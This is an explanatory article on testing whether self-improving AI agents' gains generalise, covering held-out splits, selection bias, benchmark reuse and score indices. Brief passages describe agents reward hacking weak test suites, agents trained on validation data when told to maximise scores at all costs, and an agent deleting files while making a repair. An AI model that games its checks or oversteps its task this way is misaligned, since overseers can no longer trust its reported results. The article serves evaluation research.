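# Held-out tests of whether AI agents' gains generalise: coding, scientific work, safety, abstention and compute budgets

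## What a held-out test of an agent has to show

A held-out test measures an AI agent on tasks that played no part in building or improving it. Machine-learning researchers have long kept back some of their data for this purpose, because a system can do well on examples it has seen before and badly on new ones. The practice matters more for agents now that developers improve them by automatic search. Such a search may run for days on the same few dozen tasks, keeping whatever scores higher, so a higher score on those tasks is to be expected. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "self-improvement" for the part of a gain that persists on tasks the agent never met during refinement, and calls the part confined to the practice tasks "task fitting". A held-out test has to show how much of a gain is self-improvement and how much is task fitting.

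### Agents and how developers improve them

An agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that lets the model act over many steps. Given a bug report, a model without a harness returns one piece of text, while the same model in a harness can open the repository, run the failing test, edit a file, run the test again and continue until a stopping rule ends the run. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model's weights: prompts, tools, memory files, the control flow that decides when the agent plans, acts or stops, and the software that manages what the model sees at each step. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a change to either can improve it.

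*ImproveAnyTask* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent by training its model without human intervention. The system prepares data, trains a small open model for one task, validates the result, and stops after 24 hours on eight GPUs or after three rounds.

Developers can also edit the harness and leave the weights unchanged. Engineers used to do this by hand, reading failed runs and adjusting the prompts. Harness evolution automates this work, and Xia and colleagues describe the usual loop. The current harness runs on a fixed set of tasks. A language model reads a summary of what went wrong and proposes several new versions, which run on the same tasks. The best scorer becomes the current harness, and the loop repeats. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes harness edits as faster and easier to undo than changes to the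 weights, but less stable.

The remaining route is a loop in which the agent rewrites itself. In *Hyperagents* (2026), one part of the program edits the code of the part that does the tasks, and the editing part can also be edited. Most published loops of this kind still change only the harness, so this route overlaps with harness evolution. Unlike in harness evolution, though, a mistake about what counts as progress can affect the part of the program that makes the next change.

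All three routes need a way to judge which version is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes this part of its definition, in which "better" always means better according to some evaluator, whether a test suite, a judging model or a person. A flawed evaluator can therefore make a reported gain misleading.

### Development, selection and held-out sets

Mender is an invented agent that repairs bugs in Python projects. Its developers have 120 bug reports, each with tests that show whether a repair works. Sixty form the development set. The search for a better version runs Mender on these, and a model studies the failures and proposes edits. Another 20 form the selection set. The developers run every candidate version on these and keep the top scorer, but the model that proposes the edits never sees the reports or any candidate's results on them. The last 40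 are the held-out set, and nobody runs anything on them until the choice is final.

The developers use the 20 private reports to choose among candidates, so those reports are not held out. Suppose that the original Mender repairs half of all such bugs, and that the search produces three candidates whose edits make no difference, so each also repairs half in the long run. On 20 reports, luck typically moves a score by about two either way. The best of the three will repair 12 or more in 58% of cases, and 14 or more about one time in six. With 14 repairs, the developers would announce a rise from 50% to 70% on reports that had no influence on the edits. Even though no answers leaked, that score is too high, because the developers chose the candidate for its high score. They should expect it to repair 20 of the 40 held-out reports.

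So secrecy keeps a task's details out of the edits, but it cannot remove the effect of choosing agents by their scores. This effect can occur without a formal contest. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls a search "evaluate-and-select" if task outcomes influence which agents it retains, expands or just tests further. Tasks whose outcomes influenced any of these decisions belong to the selection set.

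Papers often use "held-out" more loosely, including for data used to choose between candidates. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains on a "held-out" split in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and adds that no promoted harness did worse on either split. But its promotion gate is meant to stop a gain on one split from coming at the other's expense, so the lack of regressions is partly a result of the gate. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes scores as held-out when they were used to choose between candidates, though it states that such scores cannot establish generalisation and goes on to test on outside benchmarks. Both papers are open about what they did, but a reader has to check what the data was held out from.

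In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the full split on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They searched for a better harness on 45 tasks, chose among the results on 10 and tested the winner on the other 34.

### Other explanations of a higher score

If Mender's new version beats the old one, a tester has to rule out at least five mundane explanations before crediting the edits with a general improvement.

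The agent may have memorised the tasks, or its developers may have built solutions to them into it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, observed that many agent benchmarks are small enough for a lookup table to score 100%. Their real-world example was STeP, which then led WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on cloned websites, with a score of 35.8%. STeP contained fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks. For instance, it reached a user's profile on the Reddit clone by adding a set suffix to the web address, which works only until the site changes its addresses. This suited its developers, who wanted procedures for tasks known in advance, but the score misleads anyone who uses the leaderboard to choose a web agent. Of the 17 agent benchmarks Kapoor and colleagues examined, seven had no held-out set and no announced plan for one.

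Wang and colleagues split the tasks to expose this kind of fitting. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. They read this as severe overfitting, which seems a little strong, because harness evolution had raised single-attempt success only from 67.6% to 69.7% even when search and scoring shared all 89 tasks, and one task in 34 is about 3 percentage points. The result does show that there was no large reusable gain to find.

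*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) directly measured lucky selection, the error in the Mender example. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes a round to a data-classification program, and the researchers used the same 2,000 examples each time to decide which to keep. They then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that no method had used. When the rule was simply to keep the best scorer, nearly one in five accepted changes brought no real gain. Even so, the final program was 7.04 points better than the first, and the reused examples overstated this gain by only 0.43 points. The overstatement may not be as small for agent developers, who rarely have 2,000 tasks. In a small diagnostic on language models, *Third Eye* (2026) reports an overstatement of zero with one candidate and 2.09 points with three.

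A sealed held-out set controls for luck in the selection but not for compute. An agent that tries five times and keeps the attempt that passes will beat one that tries once, on old and new tasks alike, even if its method is no better. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues found that retrying up to five times with slightly more randomness matched the best of the elaborate agents then published, one of which cost over 50 times as much. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with 2026 models. On Terminal-Bench, five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks when unit tests picked the winner. Harness evolution on the same budget solved 79.0%, even when a success in any of its five rounds counted.

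An exploited grader is harder to catch, because the exploit still works on new tasks marked by the same grader. If Mender learns to write code that passes a weak test suite without fixing the bug, it will appear to repair new bugs just as well when similar tests mark them. To detect this reward hacking, the tester needs a different grader, not just new tasks. Xia and colleagues faced a version of the problem in office and legal tasks, where a model grades the work and a harness might simply learn to write in a style that the model scores highly. They therefore repeated the experiment on engineering designs that a simulator grades, and the gains remained.

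Finally, an agent that improves on some tasks may get worse at others. TTHE, one of the earlier methods that Xia and colleagues compared, gained 1.7 points on the legal tasks used for its search but lost an average of 1.7 points across three other suites of office work. When Xu and colleagues made refined agents replay games the agents had already played, performance also fell in 8 of 18 pairings of method and game. *Third Eye* reports that much of the harm in its experiments was to performance on target tasks and unfamiliar ones, which a test of old skills alone would have missed.

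### Why one kind of test is not enough

A coding benchmark of any size can rule out only some of these explanations. All 120 of Mender's bug reports describe bugs that can be fixed, so a version that never gives up is not penalised, and a search that rewards completed repairs will tend to favour it. The set would have to include unfixable reports to show whether the new Mender invents a repair where the old one stopped and said that the report lacked the information it needed. Similarly, a test suite that checks only the repaired function will pass an agent that deleted somebody's files while making the repair.

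A full evaluation combines five kinds of test. Coding and scientific tasks measure whether ability transfers. Both are included because coding usually offers a quick automatic check on each attempt, while checking a scientific result may require data or experiments that the agent cannot consult as it works. Habits formed under instant feedback may therefore not suit scientific work. Tests of safety and of abstention (stopping, and saying so, when a task cannot or should not be completed as given) measure whether the agent still behaves as well as it did before the improvement. Tests at fixed and varied compute budgets measure whether the gain amounts to more than the effect of extra compute.

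Both the test and the claim based on it must cover ability and conduct. *PRECEPT* (2026), which is about coding agents that learn to write more secure code, starts with conduct and requires the agent to become more secure on tasks it has not yet seen "without breaking what works". The second half of that condition is needed because an agent that refused to write any code would be perfectly secure. The training, validation and test tasks come from separate families, and the learning procedure receives nothing from the test tasks.

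### The form of a testable claim

"Mender 2 is better" cannot fail a test, because it leaves open better than what, and at what. Sun and colleagues give the bare form. Let *Q* be a population of tasks, and let *V*(*A*) be the average score that agent *A* would get over the whole of it. The gain of a new agent *B* over the old one is then

$$\Delta(B, A) = V(B) - V(A)$$

and a held-out set is a sample from *Q* that serves to estimate this difference. The formula needs two agents and a population. It takes the cost for granted, and for agents the cost has to be explicit, since almost any agent scores higher with more to spend.

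At a minimum, *A* should be the starting version on the same model. It should run in the same period as the new version, as in Xia and colleagues' experiments, so that changes in the servers or tools affect both. If the claim is that the new harness has a better method, the old version should also be allowed to spend the same amount of money in a simple way, such as on retries.

The population of tasks a test draws on limits what anyone may conclude from it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more its held-out tasks must differ from its training tasks (the next section covers how to choose the degree of difference). An agent's cost includes both what it spends on each task and the one-time cost of the search that produced it. That search can be worth paying for. When Kapoor and colleagues tuned a question-answering agent for both accuracy and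 cost, the tuned version became the cheaper one overall after 1,350 tasks.

For Mender, a complete claim might read:

> Mender 2 (the evolved harness) repairs at least 5 percentage points more bug reports than Mender 1 (the harness the search started from), and both use the same unmodified model. The reports come from Python projects that supplied no tasks for development or selection, and all postdate the model's training data. Each agent may spend up to 2 dollars per report. Mender 1 may spend any remainder on more attempts and use the project's visible tests to choose among them. Separate tests, hidden from both agents, grade the repairs. The share of runs that alter files outside the project is no higher for Mender 2 than for Mender 1. Both agents also receive matched pairs of one fixable and one unfixable report, and the share of pairs in which the agent repairs the fixable one and stops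 on the unfixable one is at most 2 percentage points lower for Mender 2 than for Mender 1. The search cost 6,000 dollars.

Every sentence in this claim could be proved false by the test, and the developers should write the claim down before they open the held-out set. It does not cover how Mender 2 would do on Java projects or with a different underlying model.

Writing the claim first also shows whether the held-out set is large enough. The 40 reports in the example are too few. If the two versions disagree on one report in five, chance alone moves the measured difference by about 7 points either way, which is more than the gain the developers hope to detect. With 400 reports, chance moves it by about 2 points.

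## Choosing how far the test tasks lie from the development tasks

Mender's developers could test the new version on more bugs from the projects it practised on, on bugs from new projects, or on programming work other than bug repair. A gain on familiar projects may disappear on new ones, so before collecting any held-out tasks, the developers have to decide how different those tasks should be, based on the claim they want to make.

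### Matching the held-out set to the claim

Under Kapoor and colleagues' rule, a more general agent needs held-out tasks less like its training tasks. They set out four levels of generality, assigned 17 agent benchmarks to them, and counted how many had a suitable held-out set.

| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem, such as US school mathematics | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
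| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Twelve of the 17 benchmarks fell short, even under a lenient count in which a stated intention to build a suitable set earned credit. Benchmarks for a whole domain did worst. Kapoor and colleagues point out that older machine-learning models did a single task, such as sorting images, so new samples of that task were enough to test them, whereas people give agents tasks that nobody listed in advance.

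Readers often have to guess how general a benchmark's designers meant it to be. WebArena, for example, had neither altered versions of its websites nor sites that agent developers had never seen. It needs the first if it is meant to test particular tasks on particular websites, because real sites change, and the second if it is meant to test web agents in general.

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) later surveyed research papers instead of benchmarks, reading 114 studies of self-improving systems in full. Of the 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested on tasks that had played no part in selection, though the figure was 45% in a random sample that a human coded independently. Both figures would include studies whose held-out tasks closely resembled the practice tasks.

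### Five distances

SelfImprove-Bench, from Xu and colleagues, divides the range into five levels, G0 to G4. It uses six games, two each for planning, reasoning and exploration. The planning games are Farm, in which the agent tries to maximise a farm's profit, and Combat, a series of card battles. The reasoning games are Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, a text adventure whose hidden rules the agent must infer from examples. The exploration games are MC, in which the agent collects resources in a browser version of Minecraft, and Astray, a maze.

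| Level | Test tasks | After practice on medium Farm | For Mender |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Instances the agent has already met | The same farm again | A report from the development set |
| G1 | New instances, same difficulty | A farm with other crops | A new report of similar difficulty |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same task | More crops, land and days | A bug that spans several files |
| G3 | Another task that needs the same ability | Combat | Finding out why a program is slow |
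| G4 | A task that needs another ability | Sweepmine | Designing the interface of a new library |

A test at G0 measures retention, not generalisation. Xu and colleagues compare the agent at the time of the replay with the agent just before it first encountered that instance. That earlier agent may already have been through several rounds of improvement, so a fall in score at G0 means that the agent has lost some ability since then, but does not mean that it is worse than the original. At the other four levels, they compare the finished agent with the original.

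G1 is the lowest level that can expose memorised answers, provided the instances are new. The generator in SelfImprove-Bench creates the held-out tasks first, then rejects any practice task with an identical description. But the description includes the random seed (the number from which the program generates the instance), so two Farm tasks with the same crops but different seeds could still count as different. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the robotics system *HarnessPAI* scored 96.5% on a set of seeds that includes the ones its developers had worked with. That score mixes G0 with G1, so it doesn't show how the system performs on new seeds alone. The survey adds that few studies in its field supply protected seeds, tasks and disturbances.

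For G2 the tester needs a way to increase the difficulty. In Farm, a level-3 task has 8 crops, 16 plots and 16 days, and a level-5 task has 12 crops, 24 plots and 24 days. Bug reports have no such levels, so Mender's developers would have to use a proxy, such as the number of files in the accepted repair or the time a human took to make it.

At G3, the old answer should not be able to solve the new task. *Hyperagents* provides a good example. Its agent writes reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. During development, the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out task, it had to raise its torso as high as possible. It does this best by jumping, which a reward for walking does not teach. The agent had to write a new reward function without practice on the new goal. Its median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 that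 the robot reached with a standard reward for height. However, both tasks used the same simulator, and part of what the agent had learned was which simulator variables it could use.

The ladder has no level for the same task at the same difficulty from a new source. Kapoor and colleagues' "changed conditions" come closer to this. The claim about Mender involves this distance, because it concerns Python projects that supplied no tasks. A team making such a claim should add this level between G1 and G2.

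### How far the gains carried in six games

Xu and colleagues tested three improvement methods that leave the model unchanged. ACE maintains a written playbook of advice, AHE revises the prompts, tools and control code, and HyperAgents (the system from *Hyperagents*) can rewrite the agent's whole code repository. Practice covered one game at a time, giving 18 pairings of method and game. After every practice task except replays, the method could revise the agent using a record of the attempt and its score.

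On new instances (G1), 16 of the 18 pairings improved, so a team that tested only there would have judged nearly all of them successes. By the published scores, 14 improved on harder instances, but only nine improved on the other game in the same category, where seven declined and two tied. Xu and colleagues report cross-category results only for HyperAgents, which gained in five of eight directions. The eight pairings that declined on replayed instances included AHE on MC and ACE on Sweepmine, both of which had improved on new ones.

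Many of the differences are small, and the results have no confidence intervals. With ACE, for example, the score on new Astray mazes rose from 0.400 to 0.420. The MC and Astray tests use five fixed tasks each, so a single task counts for 0.2 of the score.

The paper also reports that rankings reverse on harder tasks. On medium Farm tasks, HyperAgents finished at 1.179 and AHE at 1.080. On hard ones, AHE led with 1.069 against 0.942, but its agent had scored 1.073 on them before any refinement, so its lead came from the harness it started with. When the methods are ranked by how much they improved their agents, the order is the same on hard tasks as on medium ones in Farm, Combat, Sweepmine and Hero. It changes only in MC and Astray, the games with five test tasks. The reversal is a good reason to test at several distances before choosing an agent, but it is much weaker evidence that a method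 which improves agents well on medium tasks improves them poorly on hard ones.

Combat is an example of gains that carry over. On hard Combat, HyperAgents' score rose from 0.233 to 1.314 and AHE's from 0.301 to 1.196. Both had written solver code that compares possible card plays, and such code still works when the battles get longer. The score of ACE, which can only write advice, rose from 0.227 to 0.385.

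How well a gain generalises also depends on the range of the practice tasks. When HyperAgents practised on one fixed Combat instance, it scored 0.772 on new medium instances and 0.507 on hard ones. When it practised on random medium instances, it scored 1.433 and 1.314. Practice on harder material did not help further, even on the hard test, where a schedule of mixed difficulties led to a score of 1.195 and one of rising difficulty to 1.080. The benefit of varied practice was less clear on Hero, where practice on a fixed instance gave slightly better results on medium tasks than practice on random ones (0.100 against 0.085).

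Labelling an agent's edits by how widely they apply is a poor substitute for testing whether its gains carry over to other tasks. Xu and colleagues used a model to classify the 915 pieces of advice and code that the agents retained. The model classified only 14.2% of ACE's, 7.8% of AHE's and 36.5% of HyperAgents' as applying beyond the game in which they arose, yet some of the gains still carried over to other games.

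### The headroom-closed index

The games have different score ranges, so Xu and colleagues convert each gain into a share of the room for improvement. They credit this headroom-closed index (HCI) to Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which is also the source of their definition of self-improvement. If *s*<sub>b</sub> is the average score before the improvement, *s*<sub>a</sub> the average score after it and *s*<sub>r</sub> a reference score, then

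$$\text{HCI} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{s_r - s_b}$$

An agent that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 with a reference of 1 has closed half the gap, so its index is 50%. A negative index means the agent got worse.

The index behaves badly when an agent starts near the reference. On new Farm instances, AHE's score fell from 1.105 to 1.080, a loss of about 2%. The reference was about 1.179, so the calculation is

$$\frac{1.080 - 1.105}{1.179 - 1.105} = \frac{-0.025}{0.074} \approx -33.8\%$$

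This looks like a collapse only because the headroom was 0.074. On Combat, where AHE started at 0.674 and had about ten times as much headroom, the same loss of 0.025 would have given −3.3%.

On hard MC tasks, AHE started at 1.000, equal to the reference, so the index's denominator is zero and the results table lists "N/A". The agent's score dropped to 0.600, the largest fall in the table, but an average of the index over games will leave out this drop.

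The choice of reference matters just as much. In Farm and Combat, a search program finds a good plan for each task, and the agent's score is its result relative to the plan's. Agents can score above 1 because the search is imperfect. On any one day in Farm, it considers planting only a single crop, so agents that mix crops can beat its plan. If the reference were 1, the index would reverse sign for an agent that starts above 1, and AHE's fall on Farm would count as a gain of 23.8%.

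The published percentages imply a reference of about 1.179 for medium Farm and 1.433 for medium Combat. Both are HyperAgents' final scores, so its 100% in these games shows that it did best of the three methods, but not how much room for improvement was left. Adding a stronger fourth method would move the other three percentages closer to zero, even though no agent had changed. For hard Farm the implied reference is about 1.30, which none of the three methods reached, and Xu and colleagues do not explain where it comes from. The reference is 1 in the remaining four games.

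This also affects the paper's most surprising transfer result. After practice on Combat, HyperAgents has an index of 109.2% on Farm, compared with 100% after practice on Farm itself. The underlying scores are 1.191 and 1.179, a difference too small to show that practice on Combat was better.

*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for experiments on self-improvement, uses the same formula but fixes the reference at the maximum score of 1 and averages the result over five benchmarks, so 100% always means a perfect score. This works wherever a maximum exists, as it does for Mender, whose score is a share of reports. If Mender's score rose from 50% to 60%, it would close 20% of its headroom. Changes near the maximum are still magnified, so developers should fix the reference before the test and publish the scores before and after the improvement next to any index.

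### Holding out the model, the tools or the task of improving

A tester can also keep the tasks the same and change the agent's model or tools. Replacing the model shows whether a harness depends on the particular behaviour of the model it evolved with, which later sections discuss for coding and abstention. Replacing a tool can show a similar dependence. For example, Mender's new prompts may rely on the exact wording of one test runner's error messages, and the developers would find this out by giving it another test runner.

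In a related test, Xu and colleagues changed the starting harness. They applied the HyperAgents method to DeepSeek Harness, an existing general-purpose harness, and its score on new Combat instances rose from 0.751 to between 0.941 and 1.326, depending on the model. So the method can produce gains without its own starting code, at least in this game, although the best of these agents scored below the 1.433 that HyperAgents reached with that code.

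The most ambitious option is to hold out the task of improving an agent. A self-improving system might get better at its work or at making improvements, and levels G0 to G4 mostly measure gains in its work. In the main experiments on SelfImprove-Bench, none of the edits that the agents kept changed the part that makes improvements. Testing that part requires giving it an agent to improve in a domain where it has never improved one.

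*Hyperagents* describes such an experiment. The researchers call the part of the system that does the tasks the task agent and the self-editing part the meta agent. They first ran the system on two tasks, the robot-reward task described above and predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. They then moved it to a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

Their measure is improvement@*k*, or imp@*k*. The tester freezes the meta agent, so that it cannot improve during the test, and lets it produce up to *k* new task agents from a given starting agent. The tester then uses validation tasks to pick the best of these. Imp@*k* is the chosen agent's score on separate test tasks minus the starting agent's score on the same tasks.

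With *k* = 50, the original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0 over five runs (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.130). The meta agent that had practised on the other two jobs reached 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630). For comparison, the researchers transferred the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system whose procedure for suggesting improvements they had adapted by hand to the first two jobs, to the third job, where it scored 0.0.

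In this experiment the practised task agent had moved along with the meta agent, so either could have produced the effect. The researchers therefore also moved each agent on its own. The meta agent alone achieved 0.620, nearly the whole effect, and the task agent alone achieved 0.100.

The original task agent scored 0.0 in mathematics grading because it did not give its answers in the required format. Part of the 0.630 gain must come from fixing this, and the experiment does not show how much. The interval for the transferred task agent alone runs from 0.0 to 0.560, so at least one run seems to have come close to the full gain without the practised meta agent. That would be consistent with agents earning most of the score once they fix the format.

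Starting from an agent that already works avoids the problem, and the researchers also tested this. They gave the practised system ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader with a test score of 0.670, and after 200 rounds the best version scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are much smaller, and without a run of the original meta agent from the same starting point, it is impossible to tell how much of them came from the earlier practice.

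The advantage also shrank with time, so in this experiment the practised system mainly gained a head start. When the researchers let the meta agent keep editing itself for 200 rounds, the practised system reached 0.640 and a fresh one 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this kind of comparison a swap test. An earlier and a later improver start from the same agent with the same budget, and the tester compares the agents they produce. The runs in *Hyperagents* that moved only the meta agent follow this design. Of the 26 studies in the census that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported a related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later versions from identical starts at a matched budget. The ignition test of AIDE², covered in the section on scientific work, is also relevant here.

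### Games as stand-ins for real work

Xu and colleagues chose games because a program can generate new instances at a set difficulty, the rules are explicit, and real tasks tend to mix several abilities. They anticipate the objection that games are not work, and reply that their testbed "complements, rather than replaces" benchmarks built on real tasks. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they claim too much, but it doesn't show whether gains would fade at the same level of the ladder in real work.

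There are reasons to doubt it. Writing solver code that did so well on hard Combat was possible because the game's rules are complete and its card draws predictable, but Mender cannot write a solver for a stranger's code base. Some of the games also test few of the abilities an agent needs. In Farm and Hero, the model reads the task and returns a whole plan in one response, so it never has to recover from a mistake halfway through.

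The upper levels also depend on whether the three abilities are real categories. If they are, gains should carry over more readily between games in the same category than between games in different ones. But HyperAgents' gains carried over in two of six directions within a category (two of four without MC and Astray) and in five of eight across categories. Transfer can also depend on direction. All three methods improved on Sweepmine after practice on Hero but got slightly worse on Hero after practice on Sweepmine, so two tasks may not have a single distance between them.

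The lower levels of the ladder are therefore more useful to developers like Mender's. These developers can check whether a report is new, comes from a new project or needs a longer repair, while a claim that two kinds of programming draw on the same ability is largely guesswork. They should spend most of the test budget on the distance they claim the gain covers, which for Mender is new projects. If the main test fails, a smaller set of tasks from familiar projects would help them see whether the gain did not carry over to new projects or never existed outside the development set.

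## Keeping the held-out set sealed

Suppose Mender's developers have collected 400 bug reports from projects that supplied no tasks for development or selection. The reports stay held out only while nothing about them influences the agent. Tasks or answers can leak into a model's training data or reach the agent through a web search during the test, which researchers call contamination. Scores can also influence the agent, even if nobody reads the tasks. Each time the developers let a version's score on the 400 reports affect what they do next, later versions may come to fit those reports better than they fit bugs in general.

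### How scores use up a test set

A long search may score a hundred candidates on the same tasks. Suppose that all 100 are equally good, that each solves half of all such tasks in the long run, and that the set has 200 pass/fail tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a candidate's measured score and its true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 59% and look 9 points better than it is. On new tasks it will go back to 50%.

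Assuming that candidates' scores are independent overstates the winner's excess. Candidates in a real search are variants of one program, so they tend to pass and fail the same tasks, and luck they all share doesn't affect which one wins. If half the variance in their scores is shared, the winner's excess falls to about 6 points.

Developers who want a guarantee instead of an average can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of *n* independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. To cover *N* candidates at once, they divide the permitted probability of error, δ, among them (a union bound). With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured score then lies within

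$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. For 200 tasks and δ = 0.05, this margin is 9.6 points for one candidate and 14.4 for 100. It grows slowly with the number of candidates (10,000 would need 18.0 points), but halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The formula is valid only if the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score. In a search, each candidate depends on the scores before it, so *N* must count every candidate that different scores could have produced, not just the ones tested. A set of 200 tasks allows 201 different scores, so if the search uses exact scores, each new candidate can multiply the number of possible histories by up to 201. By the hundredth candidate, the margin exceeds 100 points and the formula no longer guarantees anything about the true score.

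Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far a loop's score exceeds its accuracy on new material. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for a task, four versions at a time for 20 generations, and the loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a set of selection items. Hu and Tang measured accuracy on 600 other items that the loop never used. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

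A set of 16 items is only slightly smaller than Mender's selection set, which has 20. The error also matters most when little real improvement is left to find. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from an already competent instruction, loops with 16 items showed apparent gains of 12.5 points in classifying questions and 14.1 in sorting bank customers' queries, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

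Stricter rules for accepting a change did not solve the problem. Hu and Tang tried significance tests, a rule calibrated on pilot runs, and confirmation of each winner on a separate half of the items. Over whole runs, none of these beat simply keeping the best scorer. A small audit did help. They scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that had played no part in selection, which required a tenth more evaluation and removed the average bias from the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so an audit of this size can detect a large overstatement but cannot confirm a small gain. The experiments involved no agents or coding tasks. Agents' results vary more from run to run, which should increase the overstatement according to Hu and Tang's model.

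### Why reuse has caused little overfitting in practice

The benchmarks of the 2010s mostly remained useful even though researchers tested thousands of models on them, which the theory suggests should have made them useless. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. In the same year Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final leaderboards of over a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

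In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested one explanation, that successful strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may look at thousands of scores, but the method they end up with is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a batch size. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible histories of scores, so the effective *N* in the bound is much smaller.

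AI agents make this testable because a fresh agent, unlike a human researcher, remembers nothing of earlier runs. An "explorer" agent trained models on eight datasets and improved them over up to several hundred attempts, guided by scores on a validation set. A second agent then compressed the explorer's strategy into 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A third, the "reproducer", received only this message and the training data. With a 32-token message, the reproducer matched the explorer's validation result to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best. With an empty message, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the improvement came from the message.

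Bertran and colleagues call this output compression. There are at most |*V*|<sup>*B*+1</sup> messages of up to *B* tokens from a vocabulary of size |*V*|, and this number replaces *N* in the bound. For a vocabulary of 100,000, a message of 32 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 examples, the margin is 19.6 points, which is too wide to be much use. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it gives every string of tokens the same weight and most strings are nonsense. It also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The successful reproductions are therefore better evidence than the bound.

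Their other experiment, input compression, limits the explorer's feedback after each submission to whether the new model beat the best so far. This adapts the Ladder, a leaderboard mechanism that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015. With the explorer's random choices fixed, each possible sequence of feedback leads to one model, so counting the sequences gives *N*. Suppose the explorer may submit 50 models and stops at the seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. On 5,000 examples this gives a margin of 4.7 points, and a sharper formula for right-or-wrong answers reduces it to 2.5 or less in the experiments. The actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

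On all eight datasets, the explorer with one-bit feedback did as well as one that saw exact scores, or slightly better. But the guarantee depends on the size of the validation set, and most of these experiments used 5,000 to 50,000 examples. On 200 agent tasks, the same count of 14 million gives a margin of 23.5 points. Mender's developers would still be wise to restrict feedback, but they could not rely on this proof. Sun and colleagues use the same principle in REUSE, their method for agents that keep returning to one benchmark. REUSE reveals only whether each change was accepted, and it divides the permitted error over all possible histories of decisions.

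To check whether the compression test could catch overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Some agents trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64. This is a good result for a detector, but the cheating was blatant. A harness that has slowly adapted to the peculiarities of one benchmark might be easy to describe in 128 tokens and still not generalise.

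Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a September 2026 benchmark in which agents do machine-learning research for 24 hours, provides independent support for compressibility. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to a model for a much shorter run. On 22 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.441 on hidden tests without the hint, 0.547 with it and 0.592 after the full research run, so the hint recovered about 70% of the gain. For Muse Spark 1.3, the hint recovered nearly all of a smaller gain, with scores of 0.403 without it, 0.447 with it and 0.449 after the full run.

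Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give a reason not to assume that agent benchmarks can be reused as safely as older ones. Blum and Hardt had suggested that reuse is safe because developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score, which are rare and reveal little about the test set. But if a benchmark reports many criteria, a submission can be the best in many different ways, and each of these reveals some information. In the worst case, the test set must grow with only the logarithm of the number of submissions when the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root of the number of submissions once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of that logarithm. Four times as many submissions then require a test set twice as large.

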